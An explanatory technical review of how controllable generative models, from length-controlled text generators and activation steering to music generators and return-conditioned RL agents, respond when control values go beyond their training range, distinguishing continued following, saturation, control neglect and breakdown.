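# How controllable generative models behave when control values go beyond the training range

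## What is a control value, and when does it fall outside the training range?

A controllable generative model takes a prompt and a second input meant to set a particular property of the output, such as the length of a summary, the star rating of a review or the smile on a face. The setting of that second input is the control value, c. It changes the model's probability distribution over outputs x from the ordinary p(x | prompt) to p(x | prompt, c). *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and sets two requirements for such a model. Its text must meet the condition and must also stay fluent, helpful and varied, but a model can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

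Length is a simple example of a control. Suppose a developer trains a sentence generator on texts of 5 to 20 words and gives the model each text's word count. The count helps predict where the text will stop, so the model learns to use it. After training, a user can enter any number. The response curve plots the output length against the requested length, and for a good model it is a straight diagonal between 5 and 20 words. A requested length of 30 words falls outside the training range.

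Suppose a model is trained on texts of 5 to 20 words and then asked for 30. The values from 5 to 20 make up the training range, which is the set of control values used in training, or the internal states those values produce. The 30 is an out-of-distribution (OOD) control value. Training doesn't determine how the model responds to it, because the loss (the error that training minimises) was only computed on texts of 5 to 20 words. A model whose output length keeps rising in a straight line to 30 can have exactly the same loss as one whose output length levels off at 20. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) ran nearly this experiment in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, and the result depended on how they fed the number into the network.

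The place to look for the training range is the data, not the dial. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick nominally trained on every length up to 20, but their data held no texts under 5 words, so a request for 3 was out of range too. Gaps can also sit in the middle. *Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* (2017) describes an image generator that met its "smiling" label only at 0 and 1 during training. Its developers then tried settings from −1 to 3, and 0.5 was as new to the model as 3 was. (At −1 the faces frowned or looked angry, which no training label had covered.)

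### Controls with a training range, and dials without one

The word count is a scalar input, a number that the model receives during training. Control tokens serve the same purpose but are symbols. CTRL, a language model from 2019, took codes for the source of a text, such as its subreddit. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a separate encoder for features that the next stretch of text should or should not show, chosen from a vocabulary of 844. Return-conditioned agents, which learn to act from recordings of earlier behaviour, take a target return, the total reward that the user wants the agent to achieve. In all these cases, a user can choose a value outside the set used in training.

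Other control values are introduced only after training. The main one for language models is steering strength. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the common steering method. Researchers run the model on prompts that show a trait and on prompts that don't, then average the activations in each group. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v. During generation, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength.

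Ordinary training doesn't involve a steering strength α, so a value such as α = 5 is neither inside nor outside the training range. The same α can also mean different amounts of steering in different methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering methods and varied the strength from 0.2 to 5 for one, from 2 to 50 for another and from 1 to 200 for a third. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) expresses the strength as a multiple of the average size of the activations, which makes it easier to compare across methods.

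With steering, the internal state h is what can leave the range. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that training concentrates activations in a typical region, and that the later layers decode a state less reliably the further steering moves it from that region. This assumption is plausible but gives no boundary for the region. The set of states that prompts can produce doesn't provide a useful boundary, because *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under mild conditions that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt's state exactly. Prompts are countable and the space of states is continuous, so a shift of any size will nearly always produce a state that no prompt can, even if the shift is gentle enough to leave the text readable. For steering, "out of range" therefore has to mean far from the typical region, which is a matter of degree.

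The guidance scale, w, is used in diffusion models, which make an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, the sampler computes one prediction with the condition (a caption, say) and one without it, then exaggerates the difference by an amount set by w. *Bridging the Gap* (2023) gives values of 3 and 5 for the samples in the Stable Diffusion paper and 8 to 13 for a video model. None of these values is used in training, and it is the sampling path, not w, that leaves the training range. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper behind the image model Imagen, explains that training images have pixel values between −1 and 1, but high guidance pushes the half-finished predictions past those bounds, and the next step starts from those predictions.

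### Three ways to be out of range

A value can simply be too large or too small, like the request for 30 words.

A control value can also be within the training range by itself but outside it in combination with other values. Suppose a review generator has one control for length and another for stars, and the five-star reviews in its training data all happen to be shorter than 18 words. The data may include 18-word reviews with fewer stars, but an 18-word five-star review is still a new combination. In the control method of Castillo and colleagues, each of 844 features is wanted, unwanted or left open, so a user cannot set any one of them too high. But there are 3 to the power of 844 joint settings, a number with about 400 digits, and no corpus covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

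Yang and colleagues chose a strength for each method on English prompts and then kept it for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With a method called HyperSteer on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the target concept appeared about as strongly as before (a gain of 0.80 against 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 2), but the loss in relevance to the prompt rose from 0.34 to 0.72. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of 13 methods, including plain prompting, so steering can't be the only cause. Prompting's loss rose only from 0.11 to 0.20, however.

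Finally, the value can conflict with the rest of the input: a length control at 5 and a prompt that asks for ten items. This is an unfamiliar combination as well, but with the extra difficulty that the prompt pulls the other way. Castillo and colleagues show what is at stake with a model trained on a mix of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a control, the model has to infer the source f from the text so far:

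p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

Whoever writes the context therefore influences p(f | context), and a few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit. Making f an input removes this term from the prediction. But a label computed from real text nearly always agrees with the text before it, so ordinary documents give the model few examples where the two disagree. Castillo and colleagues therefore splice segments of documents together in training, which makes the preceding text less predictive and the model more reliant on the label.

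### Four outcomes, and how a sweep separates them

Past the edge of the range a model may show continued following, where the property goes on changing as requested. It may show saturation, the flattening of the response curve, where a higher control value no longer changes the property. In control neglect the output no longer depends on the control value, though it may still be of good quality. Breakdown is a loss of quality that the control value causes: incoherence, repetition, failure at the task. For the length control, with invented numbers for the average output in words, the four might look like this:

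| Outcome | Asked for 10 | Asked for 20 | Asked for 30 | Asked for 40 | Text at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued following | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | reads normally |
| Saturation | 10 | 20 | 22 | 22 | reads normally |
| Control neglect | 10 | 20 | 13 | 13 | reads normally |
| Breakdown | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | one phrase over and over |

To find out which row a model is in, an experimenter keeps the prompts fixed, steps the control value from well inside the range to well outside it, draws many outputs at each step, and scores the property and the quality separately. The top and bottom rows have identical response curves and can be distinguished only by quality score. In both saturation and neglect, the response curve goes flat while the text stays intact, so it helps to know what the model does without the control. If its uncontrolled texts average 13 words, the model stuck at 22 is still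 responding to a high request and the model at 13 is not. The fall back to 13 is an example of reversion, a return to outputs that were common in training, whatever the user requested. Reversion often occurs with neglect, but broken output can also revert, for example by looping on a stock phrase.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) applies a version of the two-part test to a steering vector that makes text more positive or more negative. The first check is for coherence, and a steering strength passes if at least 75% of replies are four words or longer, have no repetition loops and don't have a thin vocabulary. The second check feeds the replies back through the model without the steering vector and measures whether their content moved in the intended direction. If a strength passes the first check but fails the second, the result looks like neglect. If it fails the first, it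 has caused breakdown, whatever the second check shows. A trait score alone isn't enough because a model can score well with incoherent fragments that touch on the right topics, which is why *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, has a separate fluency score.

A single sweep of control values can produce several outcomes, so what it shows depends on where it stops. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) marks three points along its curves: where behaviour flips, a sweet spot, and collapse. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly straight response curves for all five moral themes it steered in one Llama model. This is evidence that the model kept following the control across the tested strengths, but not that it would do so at stronger ones.

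Some curves don't fit the scheme well. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) uses a control value to blend two fine-tuned models, one at 0 and the other at 1. Control is smooth between these values and stable from about −1 to 2, but outside that range the attribute score changes unpredictably. This behavior is neither following nor a plateau, and we can't tell whether it is breakdown without a quality score.

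### Losing the control, or losing the prompt

A model can stop following instructions in two ways. Its output can stop tracking the control, as when the user asks for 30 words and gets 13. The output can also match the control but ignore the rest of the request, as when the user asks for 30 words about a harbour in the past tense and gets 30 words about something else. This second failure counts as breakdown even when every sentence is fluent, because the model has failed at the task.

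Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a Llama model towards 50 behaviours and scored the answers' relevance to the user's question from 0 to 100. The steered answers averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that received the behaviour as a written instruction. The steered average pools all the trials, presumably including strengths that nobody would use in practice. Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they report results at a strength chosen for the best overall balance. On the small Gemma model, the A-PSR method gained 1.31 points on the target concept but lost 0.48 on relevance and 0.07 on fluency, each on a scale of 0 to 2. Some of the lost relevance comes with the task, since the training examples had to include the concept even if that made them less coherent, and plain prompting also lost between 0.11 and 0.30. However,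 relevance was judged only by topic, so an answer that ignored a required tense or format would not have lost points.

### Entropy, variety and perplexity

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and sampling one. Output entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures the uncertainty of that distribution in bits. If four tokens are equally likely, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the most likely token contributes about 0.04 bits and the others about 0.07 each, so the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Entropy is low when only a few tokens are likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the next-token distribution collapsing onto a few tokens under strong steering, which is a fall in output entropy.

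Variety across samples is how much the outputs differ when the same input is run many times, and it is distinct from entropy at each step. Suppose a model picks the first word of a 20-word text from four equally likely options and is then certain of the other 19. It can produce four different texts, although its entropy averages only 0.1 bits per word. Conversely, a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same text every time, however high its entropy. *Bridging the Gap* attributes "mode collapse" to large guidance values. This is a loss of variety among images, which does not by itself establish anything about uncertainty at a single step.

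Studies often report a third quantity, perplexity under a second model. The experimenter gives the finished text to another language model and measures how hard each token is for it to predict, on average. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually treat low perplexity as a sign of good, fluent text. But a phrase repeated twenty times becomes very easy to predict after the first few repetitions, so broken output can score better than varied text. The score also doesn't measure how uncertain the first model was when it wrote the text. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick check the quality of generated text with perplexity on a test set, but this measures how well the model predicts sentences that people wrote, and it can be low even when the model's own 30-word sentences are poor.

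## Do generators keep following a control beyond the range they were trained on?

Some generators keep following a control beyond the range they were trained on, and whether they do can depend on a detail as small as how the number is fed into the network. In an early, direct test in 2021, Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick left part of a control's range out of training and then requested the missing values.

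### Requests for 21 to 30 words

The main data came from SNLI, a large collection of short English sentences. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained an LSTM and a Transformer on sentences of up to 20 words, then requested sentences of 21 to 30 words. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries forward a memory of earlier words, while a Transformer, the design behind current language models, combines information from all the earlier words at once. At each step, the network received the previous word, the requested length and the number of words written so far.

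They compared four ways of encoding the number. A learned embedding is a table with one row of adjustable values for each possible length. A sinusoidal encoding turns the number into the heights of several waves with different frequencies. The raw scalar is the number itself, and the repeated scalar is a list of copies of it.

The percentages below are the share of texts with exactly the requested length. The typical miss, in words, is the square root of the reported mean squared error.

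| Encoding | LSTM, up to 20 | LSTM, 21 to 30 | Transformer, up to 20 | Transformer, 21 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding | 52.5% | 10.0% (miss 14.0) | 82.0% | 11.1% (miss 13.3) |
| Sinusoidal | 43.0% | 8.9% (miss 6.3) | 80.0% | 13.3% (miss 8.5) |
| Raw scalar | 95.5% | 93.3% (miss 0.3) | 81.0% | 62.2% (miss 0.7) |
| Repeated scalar | 95.5% | 100% (miss 0.0) | 49.5% | 7.8% (miss 5.8) |

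With the raw scalar, the LSTM was about as accurate outside the range as inside it. The Transformer fell to 62.2%, but most of its misses were by a single word, so its response curve kept climbing too. The learned embedding failed in both networks. (A squared error has no sign, so it doesn't show whether those sentences stopped early or ran on.)

The samples were probably small. Every accuracy for 21 to 30 words is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests that each was measured on about 90 generated sentences. If so, 10.0% and 11.1% differ by one sentence, and 93.3% and 62.2% differ by 28. The tables also give no spread across repeated training runs, which would matter for an odd result like the 7.8%.

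A sentence can have the requested length and still be poor. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick chose to show one sample from a model that had trained on sentences of 10 words or fewer and was asked for 13: "a boy sleeping in his driveway going to arrive on the beach". It has exactly 13 tokens, counting the full stop, but barely makes sense. The control may not be the cause, since a small model can also write odd sentences at familiar lengths. But the experiment has no quality score for the long sentences, so we can't tell whether the model is still following the control or breaking down.

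### Why the form of the number matters

During training, a 12-word sentence updates only row 12 of the embedding table. No training sentence has 25 words, so row 25 keeps its random initial values. Nothing in the design links row 25 to row 24. A request for 25 words therefore gives the network an arbitrary vector, and the output depends on that vector's random values.

A length supplied as a raw scalar doesn't need a table row for each value. The network multiplies the number by a weight w, fitted on training lengths from 5 to 20, so a request for 25 contributes 25w where a request for 20 contributes 20w. The trend learned in training therefore continues through this first step, though later steps can bend or flatten it.

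The running count makes the task easier still. Let c be the requested length and n the number of words so far. A network can solve the task with a rule such as "stop when c − n reaches zero". Suppose c is 27. After seven words the difference is 20, and from there it falls through values that appeared in training. Only c and n are unfamiliar, and their size cancels in the subtraction. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick didn't look inside the networks for such a rule, but it would explain how an LSTM could match ten new lengths almost perfectly. A learned embedding doesn't allow this subtraction, because its rows for high values are noise.

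The sinusoidal encoding falls in between. At 25, the fast waves take values they also took at smaller numbers, but the slow waves take new ones, so the combination is new even though some of its parts are not. Its errors were smaller than those of the learned embedding, which suggests that the trend partly continued.

The repeated scalar is harder to explain. Copies add no information for the first layer of an LSTM, because multiplying each copy by its own weight and summing the results is the same as multiplying the number by one combined weight. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick included the copies to give training more chances of starting from useful random weights, which may have helped the LSTM. A Transformer usually rescales its internal vectors to a standard size, so a long block of identical large numbers could crowd out everything else, including differences in the number itself. This is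 a guess that the experiment doesn't test.

The advantage of the raw scalar also does not hold everywhere. A second task was to paraphrase a question at a requested length, using a dataset of paired Quora questions with the same meaning. With a raw scalar, the LSTM hit 94.9% of the lengths from 21 to 30, while the Transformer hit 1.1%. The Transformer had hardly learned the control, however, since it hit only 14.7% of the lengths within the training range.

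The models also did poorly when asked for sentences shorter than those in training. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick retrained the SNLI models on 7 to 30 words and requested fewer than 7. The LSTM produced the exact length 15.0% of the time with the raw scalar and 55.0% with the repeated one, though its typical miss was under two words in both cases. The Transformer's rates were 0.0% and 8.3%. Unfamiliar word positions therefore can't fully explain the Transformer's trouble with length. It needs a marker for each position, and positions past 20 were new to it in the long-sentence tests, but every position in a four-word sentence is familiar. It may be harder to finish a sentence early than to add another phrase.

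The advice to feed in the raw number is well supported for LSTMs controlling length. For Transformers, the supporting evidence comes from only one of two datasets and covers only one direction.

### Edits and star ratings

Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick also controlled how far a paraphrase departs from the original question. They measured this as the share of distinct words across the two texts that appear in only one of them, scaled from 0 to 10. The models trained on values up to 7 and were then tested on 8, 9 and 10. With the repeated scalar, the LSTM's typical error rose only from 1.7 points to 2.1. The Transformer missed by about 4.7 points with the raw scalar and 4.6 with the learned embedding, so the raw scalar gave it no advantage, even though this control also came with a running value.

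A half-written review has no running star rating that the network can compare with the target, and an extreme rating may need words that the training reviews didn't include. In one test, models trained on reviews with two to five stars had to write one-star reviews, which a separate classifier rated. With the repeated scalar, the LSTM got 35% right and the Transformer 36%. These scores are not much lower than the 46% and 48% within the training range, and the classifier itself was right only about 65% of the time on real reviews.

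The learned embedding produced the opposite of the request. Its mean squared error with the LSTM was 15.7, and the largest possible error for a one-star request is four stars, or 16 when squared, so the classifier must have rated nearly every text at five stars. An untrained embedding row is therefore not a neutral setting.

Extrapolation in the other direction mostly failed. Models trained on one to three stars got no more than 20% of the four- and five-star requests right, whichever encoding they used. The LSTM with a repeated scalar had a mean squared error of 2.2, while a model that always wrote three-star reviews would score 2.5 if requests for four and five stars were equally common. The result looks a lot like saturation at the edge of the training range, although Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick found some convincingly positive reviews among the samples.

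### Game levels: taking the number away

A running count lets the network compare its progress with the target. Some game-level generators make this comparison outside the network.

In *Controllable Path of Destruction* (2023), Siper, Earle and colleagues trained a generator by damaging finished levels one tile at a time and teaching a network to reverse each change. At first they gave the network an absolute target, such as five enemies. Five finished levels provide at most five different targets, and in early experiments the network couldn't handle any others. They give no figures for this failure, but it's the same problem as in the untrained row.

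Their solution was to give the network only the direction of the change needed, not the target itself. Before each edit, the program measures the level and passes the network +1 if the property should go up, −1 if it should go down and 0 if it should stay the same. While the path is shorter than 20, targets of 20 and 37 both produce +1, so the network never receives an unfamiliar number, however extreme the target is. It can still fail, because a level with a very long path may itself be unlike anything in training, or because a path that long may not fit on the board.

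Did anyone test these generators on targets outside their range? Siper and colleagues come closest, with two example levels. They list solution lengths from 10 to 31 steps for the control, and one example shows a request for 37 that yielded 31. This looks like saturation exactly at the edge, but the program stopped as soon as a playable level came within 6 steps of the target, and 31 is 6 short of 37. The generator may have been able to go on. In the other example, a request for an enemy at least 18 tiles away gave 14, past the listed maximum of 12 and again within the tolerance. Two pictures don't make a response curve, but they do hint at some following beyond the range. (Control over the number of enemies failed even inside the range, probably because most of the training levels had similar numbers.)

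The direction signal came from *Learning Controllable Content Generators* (Earle, Edwards and colleagues, 2021), which trained generators by rewarding each edit that brought a level closer to its target. It didn't test targets outside the training range. For path length, that range ran from 0 to 112 steps, the length of the best zigzag path on the 14-by-14 board, which left little room to test longer paths. Control still weakened towards the longest paths, which the generator learned late in training, so weak control at an extreme can occur because a target is difficult, even if training included it. Some pairs of targets were also impossible, since a board can't have both the longest path and the largest number of separate regions, and a flat response curve for those pairs reflects the board's geometry rather than a failure to generalise.

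*Level Generation Through Large Language Models* (2023) put a label such as the solution length in front of each training level, but it drew its test labels from the training set, so it didn't test extrapolation either.

In *Scaling, Control and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Level Generators*, Earle, Jiang and Togelius (2024) trained maze generators on boards of 16 by 16 tiles and tested them on boards of up to 32 by 32. At the training size, generators that received the whole board as input did better, with an average reward of 51.4 against 22.5 for generators that received only an 8-by-8 window around the current tile. On the largest board, the small window scored 59.1 and the full view −14.7. The researchers suspect that a generator with the full view uses the border to work out absolute coordinates and then reproduces a memorised layout. A generator with a small window has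 to learn local rules, which still apply on a bigger board. Board size isn't quite a control value, and the reward combines several goals, but the pattern resembles the length results, where relative information also carried over better than absolute information.

### Faces and time series

The image generator in *Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* receives each label as a number, alongside random noise. The training values 0 and 1 therefore define a direction, and new values can continue along it above 1 or go the opposite way below 0. Setting "smiling" to −1 produced frowns, and setting "pale skin" to −1 produced darker skin, for which the data had no label.

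The training method may have helped the generator follow labels above 1. A separate classifier checks whether each generated face shows the requested feature, and a parameter sets the target ratio of the classifier's error on generated faces to its error on real photographs. The developers set this ratio to 0.05 for the extrapolation test. At this setting, even a label of 1 produced skin paler than almost any in the photographs, so the generator was already exaggerating the feature before the label exceeded 1. The evidence consists of example faces, without scores for the feature or image quality, so it shows that a generator can follow a control beyond its training range but not how often this happens.

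In *Time Series Simulation by Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested a generator beyond its training range on data with a known distribution. They created 1,000 points whose centres lay along a line and whose spread grew towards both ends. They trained the generator on the middle 60%, then gave it the conditions for all 1,000 points, including the outer 20% on each side. The generated points kept spreading out as the true ones did, whether the spread grew slowly or quickly.

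Fu and colleagues point out that ReLU networks compute functions made of straight pieces. They use this to explain how a generator learns a distribution, not how it extrapolates. But it also suggests why a trend might continue outside the training range, since such a function follows a straight line past its last bend. The test favoured this behaviour because the correct answer outside the range followed the same trend as inside it. The comparison was also lenient because it pooled all the points, 60% of which were inside the training range. A trend that levelled off or reversed just past the edge would be a much harder test, because no amount of data from the middle of the range would reveal the change.

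Bao, Ang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Controllable Time Series Generation*, build the straight line in on purpose. Their model compresses each series into a short vector μ, and a separate function maps outside conditions, such as the weather, to that vector. For a condition c beyond the data, they take two known conditions c₁ and c₂ with vectors μ₁ and μ₂ and extend the line through them:

μ = μ₁ + γ(μ₂ − μ₁), where γ = (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

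If the known conditions are 10 and 20, a request for 30 gives γ = 2, so the vector is twice as far from μ₁ as μ₂ is. Reliability is expected to fall as the request moves away from the data, and the approach may not work for categories without a natural order.

Bao and colleagues tested the method on air-quality records from two Chinese cities and on boiler sensor data. No real series existed for the extreme conditions, so they counted a generated series as a success if a detector for unusual series flagged it. The detector's accuracy on generated series was 89.1% and 93.8% for the two cities, higher than the 82.4% and 82.8% on real held-out data. For the boiler it was 68.8%, against 73.3% on real data. But such a detector also flags nonsense. A separate measure of how close the generated series stayed to the originals gave good results, which makes nonsense less likely. Neither test shows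 that a series generated for extreme weather resembles what extreme weather would produce.

### Music: unfamiliar without being extreme

A control can also leave the training range by being too simple. In *Music ControlNet*, Wu, Donahue and colleagues (2023) trained a music generator on the most prominent note at each moment, the loudness and the beat, all extracted from recordings. Users would supply cleaner controls, so the team also tested controls made by hand: classical melodies played on a piano, smooth hand-drawn loudness curves and stretched beat patterns from existing songs.

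The generator followed the handmade controls better than the extracted ones. It matched 78.2% of the melody notes, compared with 58.3%, and the correlation between requested and actual loudness within each clip was 0.99, compared with 0.89. At least part of this improvement has a simpler explanation than the one Wu and colleagues give, which is that the model generalises to unfamiliar controls. Smooth curves are easier to match than the jittery ones extracted from full recordings.

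The music often got duller. The generator might copy the melody on a single instrument over one constant chord, or follow the loudness curve with a monotonous bass. The distance between generated and real music, on a standard measure where lower is better, rose from 1.34 to 1.81 for melody and from 1.17 to 2.93 for rhythm. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since music that follows an unusual control should differ from ordinary recordings. But the generator stayed closer to the music it had trained on when the researchers specified the loudness for only part of each clip. The distance fell from 2.18 to 1.52, while the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

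The generator was trained only on clips of about 6 seconds, but it can produce longer ones without any change to the network, which applies the same small filters along the whole clip. Melody accuracy rose slightly, from 78.2% at 6 seconds to 82.8% at 24, while the distance from real music grew from 1.81 to 2.54. The generator still followed the melody at four times its training length, but its output became less like real music, which the control score doesn't measure.

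## Why do some models ignore an extreme request while others fail on it?

Return-conditioned agents routinely receive extreme requests. They learn to act from a fixed set of recordings, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. The recordings might show a simulated two-legged robot that earns a reward at every step for moving forward, and the sum of those rewards over an episode is the episode's return. Most recorded episodes are mediocre and the user wants something better, so the target return is often OOD, above the best return in the data.

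### From recordings to a request

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known design. It labels every step of every recorded episode with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. An episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 3 gets the labels 5, 3 and 3. A Transformer then learns to predict the next recorded action from the most recent labels, states (what the agent observes) and actions. The network learns only which actions go with which labels, because the training does not reward high returns.

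After training, the user supplies the first label. If the user asks for 5 and the first action earns 2, the program lowers the label to 3 before the next step, and it keeps subtracting what each action earns until the episode ends.

When a request is impossible, the label looks less and less like those in the recordings as the episode goes on. Suppose the user asks for a total reward of 5,000 over 1,000 steps and the agent earns 4 per step. With ten steps left, the agent has earned 3,960, so the label is still 1,040, while similar recordings would have a label of about 40 at that point.

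Chen and colleagues swept the target return over a wide range on Atari video games and simulated robots. Achieved and requested returns were highly correlated on every task, and they were almost equal for the game Pong and two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, a submarine game, requesting more than the best recorded episode could still raise the achieved return, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But the returns involved were low. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player 100, the Decision Transformer reached 2.5 in Seaquest.

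### A sharp drop and a level line

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a much simpler network that reads only the current state and a target for the average reward per remaining step.

They tested RvS and the Decision Transformer with a range of target returns on three sets of recordings of walker2d, the two-legged robot. The "medium" set comes from an agent about a third as good as an expert, and "medium-expert" adds an equal amount of expert data. "Medium-replay" records an agent's training up to the medium level, so most of its episodes have low returns. On medium and medium-expert, both networks continued to perform well when the requested return exceeded the best recorded one. On medium-replay, RvS's performance dropped sharply soon after that point, while the Decision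 Transformer's stayed level.

Those curves show one run. Nguyen and colleagues also report averages over ten runs in which they asked for an expert's return, on a scale where the expert scores 100. The remedy in the table is their own and is explained below.

| Recordings | RvS | RvS with remedy | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
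| hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| halfcheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| halfcheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Average of all nine sets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The halfcheetah results fit the pattern of one network breaking and the other not, but the other results fit it less well. On walker2d medium-replay, the two networks scored about the same at the expert's return, so the Decision Transformer's line was level but not high. On hopper, RvS did much better than the Decision Transformer.

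The level line is saturation rather than control neglect. The sweep by Chen and colleagues also used medium-replay recordings for the robots, and on Walker the achieved return rose almost one for one with the request. Higher requests therefore did raise the score, and only the excess had no effect.

### Can attention drop a strange number?

Nguyen and colleagues trace the difference to attention, the step in which a Transformer weights each token's contribution to the next layer. The Decision Transformer receives the return as a separate token, so it can give the return a weight near zero and still predict a sensible action from the states. RvS mixes the return with the state in its first layer, so an unfamiliar return affects everything the network computes.

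A Decision Transformer normally represents the return and the state as separate tokens, which may let its attention layers ignore a requested return outside the training range. DT-Concat, a variant built to test this, joins the two into one token at each step. Its achieved return depended strongly on the requested return and fell quickly once the request left the training range, which supports this explanation.

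The test shows that the separate token matters, but it doesn't quite show that attention is the reason. Measuring attention weights at ordinary and extreme requests would make it more convincing. Another possible explanation is the rescaling that may have hurt the Transformer with repeated word counts. The Decision Transformer rescales each token after the first layer, so once the return is large, doubling it hardly changes the rescaled vector. The response curve would then flatten even if the attention weights stayed the same. If DT-Concat rescales its joined token in the same way, a very large return would leave little of the state in the rescaled vector, and the network would lose information about the robot's pose.

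RvS has a further problem because it divides what remains of the request by the number of steps left. In the example above, a request for 5,000 starts at 5 per step, but with ten steps left it has grown to 104 per step, and no recording of this robot contains anything like that. This can't explain DT-Concat, which works with sums. And since RvS coped on the better walker2d recordings, its design alone isn't enough to cause a breakdown. The data must also contain too few good episodes to learn from.

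### Teaching the flat line

The remedy has two parts. The first, trajectory weighting, makes training use good episodes more often. Nguyen and colleagues sort the episodes into 20 bins by return and draw from each bin with a probability proportional to

f / (f + λ) · exp(−|r − r*| / κ)

where f is the bin's share of the episodes, r is its average return and r* is the best return in the data. They set κ to the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. If that gap is 1,000, a bin 1,000 below the best gets a factor of 0.37 from the exponential, and a bin 3,000 below gets 0.05. The first fraction, with λ at 0.01, keeps training from leaning too heavily on a bin that holds only a handful of episodes.

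The second part is the conservative penalty. The program takes episodes from the top 5% and adds a random amount to their labels, so that the starting label is between the best recorded return and about 3,500 above it. Training then penalizes the squared distance between the action the network predicts under the inflated label and the recorded action. This in effect extends the training range, because labels above the best return now occur in training and the network is trained to respond to them by acting as in the best episodes.

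The penalty's effect depends on which episodes it is applied to. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to all episodes, results on the medium-replay data were poor because the network learned to output actions from bad episodes when given high requests. Weighting the episodes without the penalty lowered RvS's score from 73.3 to 54.5 on walker2d medium, and performance still dropped when requests exceeded the best return.

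Together, the weighting and the penalty raised RvS's average score by 18%. More than 60% of that gain came from two halfcheetah datasets on which plain RvS had collapsed. The Decision Transformer gained 8%, possibly from the weighting alone, because Nguyen and colleagues define the penalty only for RvS.

Capping requests at the best recorded return would be a simpler fix, but the best setting for plain RvS differed between datasets. It was 0.8 times the best recorded return on walker2d medium and equal to that return on the other two walker2d sets. A fixed cap also rules out extrapolation, which the penalty allows. When Nguyen and colleagues requested five times the best recorded return in the Atari games Seaquest and Qbert, plain RvS scored about zero, while RvS with both parts did much better than any recorded episode.

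The flat line suits a user who wants the highest score available, because the quality of the behaviour doesn't drop. But requests for 5,000 and 10,000 produce the same behaviour, and the user can't tell from the output that the control has stopped working.

### Return labels that hardly matter

Some users want a particular level of performance. A game developer, for example, might need one model to provide opponents for both beginners and experts. With this use in mind, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, tested whether the Decision Transformer follows requests inside the training range.

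A return-conditioned transformer trained on medium-replay recordings of a four-legged robot called ant achieved about the same return whatever return was requested, so it neglected the control even at ordinary values. Its first attention layer gave most of the weight to the state tokens and very little to the return tokens. A small weight doesn't prove a small influence, since a token can carry a strong signal, but here the flat response curve also suggests that the requested return had little influence.

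If the network barely uses the requested return, that is enough to explain why the achieved return stays level when requests go past the training range. Tanaka and colleagues requested seven evenly spaced returns, from roughly the bottom 5% to the top 5% of each dataset, and measured the average gap between the requested and achieved returns on a scale where that span is 100. An agent that always landed in the middle would miss by 28.6 on average. The Decision Transformer did not do much better on ant medium-replay, where it missed by 23.2. It missed by only 8.1 and 7.2 on walker2d and halfcheetah medium-replay, so it clearly used the return there, as Chen and colleagues had found.

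On walker2d medium-replay, the Decision Transformer follows the requested return within the training range and levels off beyond it, while on ant it hardly follows the requested return at any value. Response curves can therefore look identical beyond the training range but have different causes.

Tanaka and colleagues' fix, RADT, removes the returns from the shared sequence. One added layer applies attention only to the returns, so their weights must sum to one and none of that weight can go to the states. Another layer uses the current return to rescale and shift the vectors for the state and action at the same step.

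| Average miss | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| ant, medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| walker2d, medium-replay | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| halfcheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Average of 12 robot datasets | 19.5 | 10.8 |
| Average of 4 Atari games | 67.2 | 21.0 |

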